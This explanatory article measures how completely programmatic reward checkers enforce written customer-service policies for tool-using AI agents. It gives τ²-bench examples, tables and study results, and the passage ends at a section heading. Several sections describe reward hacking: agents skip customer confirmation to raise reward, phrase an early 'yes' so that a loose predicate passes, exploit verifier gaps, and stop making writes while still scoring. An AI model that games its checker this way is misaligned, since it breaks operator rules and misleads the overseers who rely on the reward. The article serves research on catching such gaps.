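# Measuring how completely a programmatic reward checker covers a written policy

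## What is a policy checker, and what does it mean for one to cover a policy?

A policy checker is a program that reads the record of a conversation between a customer-service agent and a customer and decides whether the agent followed the business's written rules. At run time, a checker can block a forbidden action before it takes effect. In training, its verdict contributes to the score the agent learns from, so the agent can break any rule the program doesn't enforce without penalty. People who train agents this way need to know how much of the policy their program enforces. This is usually called "coverage", but the term refers to several quantities that can differ widely for the same program.

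### Agents, simulated customers and rewards

The agents are large language models that can call tools, which are functions that look up or change records in a company's database. A call that changes the database is a write, and a call that only returns information is a read. The company also gives the agent an operator policy, the written rules about what it may do and say, usually in the model's instructions.

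Much of the research uses *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated help desks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The airline has 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, with six write tools, six read tools and 50 tasks. A second language model plays the customer, working from a short scenario. In one scenario, the customer wants to rebook a flight she took on May 10 and add a passenger, but will drop the passenger if the price passes $500. A trajectory is the full record of one episode, including its messages, tool calls, tool results and database changes.

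In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts many tasks, a reward function scores each trajectory, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a program computes the score, nobody has to read the conversations. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that success in τ²-bench's airline and shop tasks depends on the final database and on whether the agent conveyed the required information. A reward can also include a term for the policy. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) writes the reward as r = u − λv, where u is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 otherwise, v is the number of tool calls that a checker would refuse, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Yu kept successful trajectories with v = 0 as examples to imitate and paired them with trajectories with v > 0 as examples to avoid, rather than optimising the formula directly. Under either method, a violation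 that leaves v at zero is not penalised unless it also makes the task fail.

### A six-clause policy and one predicate

The following extract, modelled on the τ²-bench airline policy, serves as the running example.

1. Get the customer's explicit confirmation before any write.
2. Read the reservation before cancelling it.
3. Cancel only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the reservation is in business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling.
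4. Give no compensation unless the customer asks for it.
5. Make one tool call at a time.
6. Give no subjective recommendations.

Each clause has a condition for when it applies and a behaviour that it requires or forbids. The original airline policy leaves only clause 2 implicit. The policy requires the agent to make sure the cancellation rules hold before it calls the tool, which the agent can hardly do without looking first. The shop's policy explicitly requires an equivalent check of the order's status. This check matters for the airline because its cancellation tool does not test eligibility, so an ineligible cancellation goes through.

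Checking different clauses also requires different parts of the trajectory. A program can check clauses 2 and 5 from the tool calls and their results. For clause 3, it needs the reservation's data and sometimes the customer's stated reason. Clause 6 concerns only what the agent writes to the customer, so a program that inspects only tool calls can't check it.

A predicate is a piece of code that returns true or false about a trajectory or a single tool call. For clause 2 it can be short:

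```
def read_before_cancel(trajectory):
    seen = empty set
    for event in trajectory:
        if event is a successful result of get_reservation_details:
            add event.reservation_id to seen
        if event is a call to cancel_reservation:
            if event.reservation_id is not in seen:
                return False
    return True
```

The code goes through the episode in order, records which reservations the agent has read, and returns false at the first cancellation of an unread one. SASY's *Policy Walkthrough*, the documentation of a tool for enforcing agent policies, gives a guard for the same requirement that tests only whether some earlier lookup returned an insurance field. An agent that read one reservation and then cancelled another would satisfy that guard but fail the predicate above, because the predicate matches reservation numbers.

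A checker is the set of predicates whose results are used to compute the reward. It rejects a trajectory when any predicate returns false. Other names for it in the literature are verifier, gate, guard and oracle.

### Violations, rejections and the two kinds of error

Let V be the set of trajectories that break at least one clause of the policy, and F the set that the checker rejects. For a perfect checker, the two sets are identical. A missed violation is a trajectory in V but not in F (written V \ F), which breaks the policy but passes the checker. A false alarm is a trajectory in F but not in V (F \ V), which the checker rejects even though it obeys the policy.

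How a programmer phrases a predicate can determine which kind of error a gap in the record causes. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that compiles written policies into rules for blocking tool calls. Some rules are preconditions, which block a call until some fact holds, and others are prohibitions, which block a call as long as some fact holds. If the fact is missing from the record, a precondition blocks the call and risks a false alarm, while a prohibition silently lets the call through and may miss a violation. The compiler therefore gives priority to preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation.

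Anyone can compute F by running the checker. V is harder to compute because someone has to read the policy and decide what it requires. Clause 1 shows how much V can depend on that decision. Yu and colleagues had an unguarded 26-billion-parameter model work through the airline tasks and examined its 353 writes. In the same transcripts, 66.3% of the writes broke the policy if each one needs its own "yes" from the customer, but only 36.8% did if one "yes" can cover a batch of changes that the agent has announced together.

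If the checker defines what counts as a violation, then V equals F, and by definition the checker misses nothing. Yu notes that the violation rates in *Policy-Verified Self-Training* use the training verifier's own criterion, so the fall it reports, from 37.2% to 10.3% of trajectories, is a fall in violations that the checker can detect. Yu and colleagues avoided this circularity by scoring the airline and shop transcripts with separate hand-written reference rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop.

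Even so, the reference rules are only a stand-in for V and can miss violations. When a language model read a sample of the transcripts against the full policy, it flagged 14 of 100 writes that the reference rules had passed, under clauses that those rules do not encode. The flagged problems included a changed destination and a price that the agent had failed to recompute. The model also makes mistakes, however. In a related comparison, 30 of its 77 disagreements with the reference rules were factual errors on its part.

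### Clause coverage and detection rate

Clause coverage is the share of policy clauses that have at least one predicate. Measuring it requires the policy text and the code, but no trajectories. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) run a similar check on policies that a language model has translated into formal rules, testing whether each relevant requirement has at least one rule. *interwhen* (2026) calls this property "completeness". Both works also test whether each rule is faithful to the text behind it, which clause coverage does not measure.

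The detection rate is the share of violating trajectories from a stated source that the checker rejects. It equals P(τ ∈ F | τ ∈ V), where τ is a trajectory from that source.

The extract shows how much the two can differ. In an invented set of 1,000 trajectories, 400 break the policy: 340 break only clause 5, because the agent sends several tool calls at once, and 60 break only clause 3. Checker A has working predicates for every clause except clause 5, while checker B has a working predicate only for clause 5. The last column of the table is for the case where an engineer then changes the software so that the agent can send only one call per turn, which leaves only the 60 violations of clause 3.

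| | Clause coverage | Detection rate, agent can send several calls at once | Detection rate, software permits one call per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A (all but clause 5) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 60 of 400 (15%) | 60 of 60 (100%) |
| Checker B (clause 5 only) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 340 of 400 (85%) | 0 of 60 (0%) |

When each violating trajectory breaks exactly one clause, the detection rate is the sum over clauses of w × d, where w is the share of violating trajectories that break the clause and d is the share of those that the checker rejects. Clause coverage instead sets every w to one over the number of clauses and sets d to 1 wherever a predicate exists. It therefore ignores how often agents break each clause and how reliably each predicate detects violations.

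Published systems show both kinds of divergence. Yu and colleagues compiled small rule sets, with ten rules for the airline and five for the shop. On the recorded writes of the unguarded agent, the airline rules refused 228 of the 234 writes that the reference rules count as violations (a detection rate of 97%), and the shop rules refused 151 of 188 (80%). Neither set refused a write that the reference rules allow. These rates count single writes, whereas the definition above counts whole trajectories. A single clause accounts for much of this success. When the rules ran live, the confirmation rule produced 61% of the blocks at the airline and 84% at the shop.

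Palumbo and colleagues instead wrote several dozen rules for each of the two domains. None of their rules enforces the one-call-at-a-time clause, and the benchmark does not score it either. In their airline runs, 34.5% of the turns with tool calls contained more than one call when the monitor was off, and 34.0% did when it was on. A checker built from those rules would have respectable clause coverage but would still miss one of the most common violations in the data.

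A clause can also have a predicate that fails on the cases that matter. SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark* reports on ten machine translations of the airline policy into formal rules. In one test task, a customer asks to cancel a basic-economy reservation after the agent has seen the same customer's unrelated business-class reservation. Clause 3 accepts business class as a ground for cancellation, but only for the reservation that has it. The clause counts as covered in all ten translations, but nine of them failed to tie the ground to the reservation and so allowed the basic-economy cancellation because of the business-class booking.

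Under these definitions, a checker gets credit for a rejection even when it rejects for the wrong reason. If an agent gives a subjective recommendation and also forgets to ask for confirmation, a predicate for clause 1 alone puts the trajectory in F. Once the agent learns to ask, the checker no longer penalizes the same recommendation. Clause coverage also depends on how someone divides the policy into clauses. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) splits a cancellation paragraph from an earlier version of the airline policy into three atomic rules, one of which is the duty to get confirmation. The extract above treats the four grounds in clause 3 as one clause. Counting them separately would give nine clauses, and a checker that enforced only those four grounds would go from 17% coverage to 44% without a change to its code.

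### Why a detection rate needs a stated source

Because the number of possible trajectories has no practical limit, the share of violations a checker catches is meaningful only for a particular distribution of trajectories. That distribution depends on the tasks, the model behind the agent, the simulated customer and the surrounding software. In the table, one change to the software raised checker A's share from 15% to 100% and lowered checker B's from 85% to 0%.

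Real agents differ just as sharply in which clauses they break. Missing confirmation was the main fault of the 26-billion-parameter agent in *NOMOS*. Palumbo and colleagues ran three much stronger models through 600 monitored airline trials, in which their system denied 93 tool calls. None of the airline denials they list concerns confirmation, and the largest group, 42 calls, concerns eligibility for cancellation. The difference is partly due to the predicates, since Palumbo and colleagues accept a confirmation from anywhere in the preceding conversation, while Yu and colleagues require a fresh one for each write. Still, a checker that tests only clause 1 could look nearly useless on the stronger models' trajectories even though it would look excellent on the first agent's.

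The simulated customer also affects which violations occur. Palumbo and colleagues had to edit its guidelines because it sometimes ended the conversation before the agent had reported the outcome of a request. Such a conversation may never reach the write in which a violation would have occurred. Training changes the distribution too, because the agent learns to avoid what the checker rejects. If checker B's 340 detected violations fell to 34 while the 60 missed ones stayed, the same checker's detection rate would drop from 85% to 36%.

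### Checking a clause and exercising it

People also use "coverage" to mean a third quantity, how much of the policy the training tasks exercise. The tasks exercise a clause if its condition holds in at least one trajectory, so that the agent has an occasion to obey or break it. Barres and colleagues use the word in roughly this sense when they write that their task generator, which combines 15 groups of small faults into 2,285 telephone-support tasks, gives "complete domain coverage". This kind of coverage doesn't measure how much of the policy any program checks.

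A clause can be exercised but not checked, and the reverse can also happen. Clause 5 applies to every tool call the agent makes, yet the rules that Palumbo and colleagues enforce include no predicate for it. If no training task involves a cancellation, the predicate for clause 2 returns true on every trajectory, even if a programmer misspelt the name of the cancellation tool. In the algebra above, clause 2 then has w = 0, so a broken predicate for it does not change the detection rate, and nobody can observe the failure.

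The number of rejections under a clause does not show how often the clause applied. Of the 93 airline calls that Palumbo and colleagues' system denied, only one was denied for failing to retrieve the reservation first, as clause 2 requires. But their eligibility rules apply only after the agent has read the reservation, so clause 2 also applied, and the agent obeyed it, in the 42 calls denied for eligibility. An evaluator therefore has to count the occasions on which a clause applied, as well as the rejections, to tell whether the agent followed the clause or it never came up. When Yu and colleagues replayed their compiled rules over recorded conversations to find any that would refuse legitimate work, the successful conversations contained no relevant call for one pairing of a rule with a tool, so the replay could not test that pairing.

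Exercising a checker well also requires some cases where the guarded action is allowed and some where it is not. Yu found that a checker's verdicts are most informative for training when both kinds of case occur and success on the task does not already imply compliance. The five airline tasks in SASY's benchmark fall short because all of them should end with no change to the database. An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score, and so would a checker that rejected every cancellation. A perfect score on these tasks is therefore evidence about missed violations but provides almost no evidence about false alarms.

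Evaluators have four main methods for finding out how V and F differ, and each holds something different fixed. Tracing clauses to predicates uses the policy text and code as written and needs no trajectories. Planting violations means changing a correct trajectory only as much as needed to break a chosen clause. Automated search keeps the checker fixed and varies the trajectories to find members of V outside F. Comparison with human auditors uses a fixed sample of trajectories and compares the checker's verdict on each with a person's.

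## What do current customer-service rewards leave unchecked, and what does training do with the gap?

Many researchers who train or test customer-service agents use a reward with no policy checker. The τ-bench benchmarks instead compare the outcome of each conversation with an answer key for that task. The policy affects the score mainly because the people who wrote the keys followed it.

### How the τ-bench reward works

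Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, defined the reward on which τ²-bench later built:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor, r_action, is 1 if the database at the end of the conversation is identical to the one in the answer key, and 0 otherwise. The second, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of information that the key lists. A program tests this by searching the messages for exact strings, such as a price, and an agent that fails either the database test or this one gets zero.

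In one retail task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. She is scripted to choose whichever saves more money and to ask how much each would save. The return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. The agent earns the reward only if it returns the bottle with the refund going to the right credit card, makes no other writes, and includes "54.04" and "41.64" in its messages. The reward doesn't depend on what the agent looks up or how it words the rest of the conversation.

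The method depends on each task having exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues wrote a script for each simulated customer, ran it with an agent based on GPT-4-turbo, and rewrote the script until they saw no ambiguity. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined every task with a low success rate. Writing tasks this way was slow, but scoring them was fast and needed no human judgment.

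Later versions kept the principle but changed the details. In τ²-bench, according to Palumbo and colleagues, the airline reward still combines the final database with required facts. The retail reward uses the final database and, for some tasks, natural-language assertions about what should have happened. None of those assertions covers the order of authentication, the validity of a confirmation, or the rule that locks an order after its items are changed. The evaluator can also compare the agent's actions with a reference list, but that comparison does not affect the final reward. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes τ³-bench as checking the database, task-specific assertions and communication requirements. τ²-verified corrects errors in the answer keys and databases and clarifies underspecified tasks.

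### What a final-state match can detect

A final-state match can detect a policy violation even though its code doesn't refer to the policy. Suppose a customer asks to cancel an economy ticket that she bought a week ago without insurance. The answer key, written to follow clause 3 of the six-clause extract, leaves the reservation active. If the agent cancels it, the agent's final database differs from the answer key's and the reward is zero. Clause coverage is zero because no clause has a predicate, but the detection rate for violations of this kind can be high.

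The match works for clauses whose violation shows up in the final records. The results for the six clauses of the running example follow.

| Clause | When a violation changes the final database |
|---|---|
| 1. Confirm before any write | Only if the customer would have refused the change |
| 2. Read the reservation before cancelling | Only if the reservation turns out to be ineligible |
| 3. Cancel only if eligible | Whenever the cancellation goes through |
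| 4. No unrequested compensation | Whenever the agent issues a certificate |
| 5. One tool call at a time | Never by itself |
| 6. No subjective recommendations | Only if the customer acts on the recommendation |

Clauses 1, 2, 5 and 6 govern how the agent reaches the outcome. The database holds the values left by the writes, but it doesn't record whether the customer agreed, what the agent had read, or how many calls it sent at once. The test of required information doesn't help with clause 6 either, because it checks only whether the required strings appear in what the agent wrote.

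Some tools reject forbidden calls, which keeps a few violations from reaching the database. The airline's tools return an error if the agent charges a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. But they don't calculate how many free bags a customer may have. The agent fills in the number of bags to charge for, and it loses the reward for a wrong number only because that number differs from the answer key.

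Yao and colleagues acknowledge that r = 1 may be necessary but is not sufficient for a successful episode, and give the example of an agent that issues a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. Some later descriptions of the benchmark drop this qualification. Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025) write in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* that an agent that breaks any policy rule receives zero reward, even if it fulfils the customer's request. That is wrong, and it conflicts with their paper's definition of the reward, which includes only the database match and the required information.

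Mishra and colleagues print a transcript from the Mei Davis task as an example of a policy violation. The agent returns the water bottle and then tries to exchange the other two items, which the policy forbids because the order is no longer in "delivered" status. The exchange tool returns an error and changes nothing, so the only write that takes effect is the one in the answer key, and r_action is 1. The agent still earns zero, but only because it quotes the savings on the pet bed and the chair separately, as $14.18 and $27.46, and never gives the total of $41.64 or the $54.04 for the bottle. If it had written those two numbers, it would have earned full reward despite the forbidden attempt.

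The answer keys can also be wrong, and then an agent that follows the policy gets zero. Mishra and colleagues report results with and without the tasks whose keys they judged faulty. The change in scores implies that they removed about 15 of the 50 airline tasks. The corrections in τ²-verified address this kind of error, which is the counterpart of a false alarm, but they don't add checks for clauses the reward left out.

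### How often violations earn full reward

Palumbo and colleagues audited the 1,368 retail trials they had run without their monitor (114 tasks, three models and four trials per combination). They searched for violations of two rules that apply to every conversation but that the scorer does not test. The agent must authenticate the customer before opening product data, and it must not change an order's address after modifying the order's items.

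| Violation | Calls | Trials | Trials with full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product data opened before authentication | 32 | 17 | 13 |
| Address changed after an item modification, in a later turn | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Address changed after an item modification, in the same batch of calls | 8 | 8 | 6 |

The address changes earned full reward because the tool for changing an address still accepts an order whose items the agent has already modified. Changing the items and then the address leaves the same records as making the changes in the permitted sequence. Palumbo and colleagues also found two trials with full reward in which the agent changed an address without first getting confirmation.

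These violations are rare. The 17 trials with early access to product data make up 1.2% of the total, and the models were among the strongest available at the time of the audit. But the reward hardly distinguishes these trials from the others. Thirteen of the 17 (76%) earned full reward, compared with 86% of all retail trials without the monitor, and with so few cases that difference could easily be chance.

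The one-call-at-a-time rule is a much larger gap. Neither the scorer nor Palumbo and colleagues' own policy checks it. Agents broke it in 20.6% of the retail turns that contained tool calls, compared with 34.5% for the airline turns. All eight batched address changes in the table also broke it.

#### Right outcomes without the required check

An agent can also reach the right outcome without checking that the policy allows it. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, call this a near-miss or latent failure. In their example, a customer asks to cancel a reservation and says she booked it that morning, and the agent cancels it without looking at the booking date. If she told the truth, the cancellation is within the 24-hour limit and the final database is correct, but if she lied, the policy forbids the cancellation.

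Rabinovich and colleagues judge each write separately. A write is adequately informed if the agent had already read all the information that the policy's conditions depend on. If it had not, but the run still ends in the correct state, the write is a near-miss. To detect near-misses, they took the guard functions that Zwerdling and colleagues' system generates from the policy text and replayed them against finished conversations. Whenever a guard would look something up, a second program searched the earlier part of the conversation for that lookup or another that returns the same information. If it found neither, it reported a latent failure.

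Six models attempted each of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-verified four times. Latent failures occurred in 8% to 17% of the trajectories that contained a call to a write tool. The rate was lowest for Qwen2.5-72B (12 of 144) and GPT-oss-120b (8 of 93), and highest for GPT-5-chat (17 of 98). These denominators include runs that failed for other reasons, so the rate among successful runs can be higher. Qwen2.5-72B reached the correct final state in only about 78 of its 200 runs, and its 12 latent failures amount to at least 15% of those 78.

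The result depends heavily on the program that searches the conversation. One of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near-misses in 7% for each of two agents. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched these labels perfectly, and the main results use it. Search code written by GPT-5.1-Codex gave rates of 17% and 20% on the same runs, because it often missed lookups the agent had made.

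The agents most often failed to look up a flight's status before moving a customer to that flight. The original benchmark had no dedicated tool for this, and Rabinovich and colleagues added one, although an agent could get the same information by searching for flights. Part of the measured rate may therefore reflect a stricter standard than the benchmark's designers intended. The method is lenient in other respects, because it covers only the conditions on write tools and leaves out confirmation, which accounted for most of the blocked calls when Yu and colleagues ran their compiled rules.

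#### Violations of the whole policy

Hua and colleagues checked τ³-bench runs for violations of any policy clause. They had two fairly small models, GLM-4.7-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, attempt each of the 164 airline and retail tasks once. Three language models then labelled every run independently. By majority label, 123 of the first model's 164 runs (75%) and 151 of the second's 163 (93%) contained at least one violation. Two people also labelled 30 randomly chosen runs and settled their disagreements, and the majority label matched theirs on 27.

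These counts include both runs that earned no reward and runs that earned full reward, so they measure how often agents of this size break the policy, not the share of violations that the benchmark's reward misses. The audit by Palumbo and colleagues also covered different agents and rules, checking three much stronger models for violations of two rules.

The same experiment gives an idea of how much a program could add. Hua and colleagues wrote 21 airline and 9 retail predicates, one for every rule they could test from tool calls and results. These detected a violation in 20 of the 123 violating runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and 29 of the 151 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. They then changed the software so that the agent had to request approval through a tool, which recorded the exact call the customer approved. With added predicates that use this record, detection rose to 77 and 87 runs. In 81 of the runs that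 the predicates still missed, the violation depended on whether the information the agent gave the customer came from either the customer or a tool. A program would have to interpret the messages to decide that.

Yu's airline count suggests a smaller gap, at least for the rules that people had already encoded. In one set of unguarded runs, 10 of 189 successful trajectories broke any hand-written reference rule. In another set, from the 26-billion-parameter agent described earlier, 17 of 98 did. Yu attributes the low figures to the final-state match, because a forbidden write usually makes the task fail as well.

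### What training does with an unchecked violation

Under the reward r = u − λv, an agent's average reward is its success rate minus λ times its average number of detected violations. A violation that no predicate detects can therefore influence training only through its effect on success.

An ineligible cancellation usually makes the task fail, so training discourages it even without a predicate for clause 3. Sending two lookups at once normally doesn't affect success, so this violation doesn't change the reward. A violation that makes success more likely raises the reward, so training makes it more common.

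Skipping confirmation may belong in the last group. Palumbo and colleagues found that the simulated customer sometimes ends the conversation right after consenting, before the agent can finish the task. An agent that makes the change without asking avoids that risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this shortcut raises the success rate from 0.70 to 0.74, and that each run contains one unconfirmed write.

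| Behaviour | Reward without a predicate for clause 1 | Reward with one, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Skip confirmation | 0.74 | 0.74 − 0.5 = 0.24 |

Without the predicate, the agent gains 0.04 by breaking the policy, but with it the agent loses 0.46. Any λ above 0.04 makes asking the better choice in this example, so the size of λ matters less than whether the predicate exists.

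The predicate doesn't have to be reliable if its errors are random. If it detects a share d of the unconfirmed writes, skipping confirmation earns 0.74 − 0.5d on average, which falls below 0.70 once d exceeds 0.08. But a program usually makes the same mistake in the same situation. If the predicate accepts any earlier "yes" from the customer, an agent can ask "Shall I look up your booking?" at the start and then make every change without asking again. This version of the shortcut has d = 0 and earns 0.74 if it succeeds equally often. The detection rate measured before training could be 90%, because the untrained agent seldom asked such a question, but it would fall as training made the question more common.

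Random errors can also do harm. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* describes training two small language models on school mathematics problems while corrupting the correctness signal at controlled rates. The models lost accuracy, and the loss persisted even with substantially more computation, although theory had predicted that such errors would slow learning without changing the final accuracy. The experiment did not involve policies or tools, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be for a customer-service agent.

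The choice of simulated customers also affects which shortcuts increase the reward. Let q be the share of tasks in which the customer misstates a fact that a lookup would have corrected, such as the booking date, and acting on the misstatement makes the task fail. Skipping the lookup lowers the success rate by q. If skipping also raises the success rate by c, for example because shorter conversations go wrong less often, it increases the expected reward whenever c is larger than q. With customers who are always accurate, q is zero and the reward never discourages the near-misses that Rabinovich and colleagues found. A developer can close this gap by adding a predicate for clause 2, or by adding enough mistaken or dishonest customers to make q exceed c.

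Even when a violation has no effect on the reward, training can make it more common. Suppose an agent succeeds with a violation in 60% of its attempts, succeeds without one in 10%, and fails in 30%. Its average reward, with the violation unchecked, is 0.7. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each behaviour has a numerical score, called a logit, that determines its probability p. An update changes each logit in proportion to p × (r − 0.7):

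- success with the violation: 0.6 × 0.3 = +0.18
- success without it: 0.1 × 0.3 = +0.03
- failure: 0.3 × (−0.7) = −0.21

After one update of size 1, the ratio of violating to compliant successes rises from 6:1 to about 7:1, although both earn the same reward. The more common behaviour gains more because the agent samples it more often. Likewise, an agent that mostly obeys an unchecked clause would tend to obey it more. A model's initial habits therefore matter most for the clauses its reward doesn't check.

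Agents can learn to exploit a checker's weaknesses during training, as they did with the first version of the verifier in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in changing environments. Closing one gap may lead a model to exploit another. *The Verification Horizon and the Anchor That Doesn't Move* (2026) describes an experiment by Ward and colleagues in which a model gave up the one shortcut that training penalised and often learned a different one.

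### Training on the checker's verdict

In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu tests the effect of including a checker's verdict in the training signal. The main experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the results returned by an agent's tools. Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each of three simulated settings (banking, travel and office work) and compiled it into rules for tool calls. A typical rule forbids sending money unless the user named the recipient or the recipient appears in the account's history.

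Yu first trained the model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate its own successful, compliant trajectories, then trained it on pairs of trajectories, one to prefer and one to avoid. Yu kept the preferred examples the same and varied how the ones to avoid were chosen, which isolates the effect of the checker's verdict. The last column gives the share of trajectories with a detected violation on tasks not used in training.

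| Training | Share of avoided examples that contain a violation | Violating trajectories afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 37.2% |
| Imitation only | | 28.8% |
| Avoid failures without violations | 0% | 31.9% |
| Avoid any failures | 55% | 20.2% |
| Avoid successful attacks | 54% | 22.0% |
| Avoid trajectories that the checker rejected | 100% | 10.3% |

Learning to avoid ordinary failures did not reduce violations beyond what imitation had achieved. The violation rate fell further when more of the avoided examples contained violations. The control that used any failures improved because more than half of them happened to break a rule, though Yu had not selected them for that. However, the experiment gives no sign that training on success alone makes violations more frequent. Violations still fell to 30.8% when the model imitated its successful trajectories regardless of the verdict.

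The same checker supplied the training signal and counted the violations afterwards, so a rule it fails to enforce would affect neither. AgentDojo separately tests whether the attacker achieved the planted goal, and the rate of successful attacks fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. This is independent evidence that the model became safer, but it doesn't show that the checker's verdict was necessary. Training the model to avoid successful attacks reduced the rate to 0.4%, and training it to avoid any failures reduced it to 1.2%.

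Part of the improvement came from the model avoiding some tools. In the banking tasks, permitted calls to the tool for sending money fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 trajectories. No trajectory accepted by the checker contained a legitimate payment. The only successful trajectories with such a payment came from a single task, and a rule had wrongly rejected them. The model therefore saw forbidden payments among the examples to avoid but had no permitted ones to imitate. In the travel tasks that require a write, success fell from 64.3% to zero in one training run.

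A related failure occurred on the τ²-bench airline tasks. After training on pairs chosen with the hand-written reference rules, the model made no writes in 60 conversations. It still succeeded in 31.7% of them, because the answer key for some tasks expects an unchanged database. The original model succeeded in 21.7%. An evaluator who checked only success and violations would have concluded that the trained model had improved and never broke a rule about writes. Yu detected the problem by also reporting the number of writes per conversation.

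Yu recommends testing for such errors before training by replaying the untrained model's successful runs through the checker and looking for writes that the task required but the checker would refuse. Applied retroactively to the AgentDojo rules, this test found wrongly refused writes in five tasks. Of the 71 successful training trajectories that the checker had marked as violations, 26 were false alarms of this kind.

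## How much can be learned by tracing each clause to a predicate?

Tracing a policy means writing down, for each clause, the predicates that enforce it. A developer can do this before any training run because it needs no trajectories. The τ²-bench airline policy is only 1,242 words long (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026, *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*), so one person can trace it by hand. The result is a table with one row per clause. Clause coverage is the share of rows that contain a predicate, but the empty rows are often more useful than the percentage because they show which rules the checker can't enforce.

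### From a policy document to a table

The most detailed published procedure comes from software development rather than customer service. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-CC, a benchmark that tests whether coding agents follow the contribution rules of 12 open-source projects. A language model extracted the rules and wrote a checker function for each rule it kept, and people reviewed its work at several points. A similar procedure for an operator policy would go as follows.

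1. Collect every text that binds the agent, including tool descriptions and templates as well as the main policy document.
2. Split the text into atomic clauses, each with one condition and one behaviour. Beside each clause, store its source span (the exact sentence and its location) and any nearby text that grants an exception.
3. Mark each clause as checkable or not, and note what evidence a check would need.
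4. Mark each checkable clause as mandatory or advisory.
5. Link each clause to the predicates that enforce it, and each predicate to the clause it enforces.
6. List the clauses that have no predicate and the predicates that have no clause.

Step 1 matters because some rules are easy to overlook. Dang and colleagues found obligations in files that no documentation page linked to. Some were in hidden comments inside templates, and a model that read only the displayed page could record the opposite of the actual rule.

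For step 2, it helps to write every clause in the same form. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) uses "When (condition), the agent shall (behaviour)" for skills, which are documents of reusable instructions for a type of work, such as editing spreadsheets. An instruction to always use Excel formulas becomes a requirement that, when the agent puts calculated values in a spreadsheet, it shall compute them with formulas. The original instruction had no condition, so the writer had to supply one to fit the form.

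Tan and colleagues don't count metadata such as the author and version, background about why the skill exists, or examples that only describe, none of which an agent can obey or break. They do count required properties of the finished work and warnings about common mistakes. A language model proposed the constraints, and people then merged duplicates, split compound constraints and discarded any that had no basis in the text.

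Reference material can inflate the count of clauses. If a page lists the methods that a software component must offer, Dang and colleagues record one obligation to conform to the list, not one for each method. An airline's table of free bags, with three membership levels and three cabins, could likewise count as one clause or nine.

For step 3, Dang and colleagues ask what a program would have to examine to decide whether an agent followed the rule. This might be the finished work, a comparison of the work before and after, or the record of what the agent did. They also try to write down what would count as a violation. If they need a word such as "reasonably" or "appropriate" to do so, the text hasn't defined a violation, and they treat the rule as a matter of judgment. They have their model identify the type of evidence first, because when it did this later, it accepted judgment rules as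 checkable.

Whether a clause is mandatory can depend on the text around it. Django and SymPy both limit the length of the first line of a commit message (the note that describes a code change), Django to 72 characters and SymPy to 71. The two rules are worded almost identically, but Dang and colleagues classed SymPy's as mandatory and Django's as advisory because the text around Django's rule allows exceptions.

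Palumbo and colleagues automate steps 5 and 6 in FORGE, their system for blocking forbidden tool calls. FORGE's translation pipeline rewrites the policy as a numbered list of atomic requirements. A language model then writes formal rules and labels each with the number of the requirement it came from. The pipeline checks that every requirement has a rule, because violations can get through where one is missing. It also checks that every rule traces back to a requirement, because the model may have invented any that don't, and these could cause false alarms.

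These links don't guarantee that a rule and its requirement mean the same thing, so the pipeline also has a model describe each rule without seeing the source text. Even with both checks, some of the translated policies required a reason from every customer who wanted to cancel, although the airline's policy makes the reason relevant only when the customer relies on travel insurance. The faulty rules had requirement numbers too, so the two-way check could not detect them.

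### The table for the six-clause extract

The table below traces the six-clause airline extract to the rules that Palumbo and colleagues wrote by hand.

| Clause | When the agent... | it shall... | Can plain code check it? | Condition tested by Palumbo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | makes a write | have the customer's explicit confirmation | Partly: it must recognise a "yes" | `UserConfirmed` |
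| 2 | cancels a reservation | have read that reservation | Yes | `ReservationRetrieved` |
| 3 | cancels a reservation | have one of the four permitted grounds | Partly: it must interpret the customer's reason | `CancellationAllowedFor` |
| 4 | gives compensation | do so only at the customer's request | Partly: it must recognise a request | `UserRequestedCompensation` |
| 5 | calls tools | make one call at a time | Yes | None |
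| 6 | writes to the customer | give no subjective recommendations | No | None |
| None | | | Yes | `ReservationHasFlownFlight` |

All six clauses are mandatory and the first four have a predicate, so clause coverage is 67%. The record contains every tool call, so an engineer could enforce clause 5 with a few lines of code. Enforcing clause 6 would first require someone to define "subjective", and the checker would probably still need a language model to read the messages.

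The last row shows a predicate with no clause. It stops a customer from cancelling a reservation after flying part of it. The full airline policy contains this rule, but the extract leaves it out. A developer who finds such a row should check the full policy for the missing clause. If there isn't one, the checker is enforcing a rule that the business never wrote.

### Which clauses belong in the denominator

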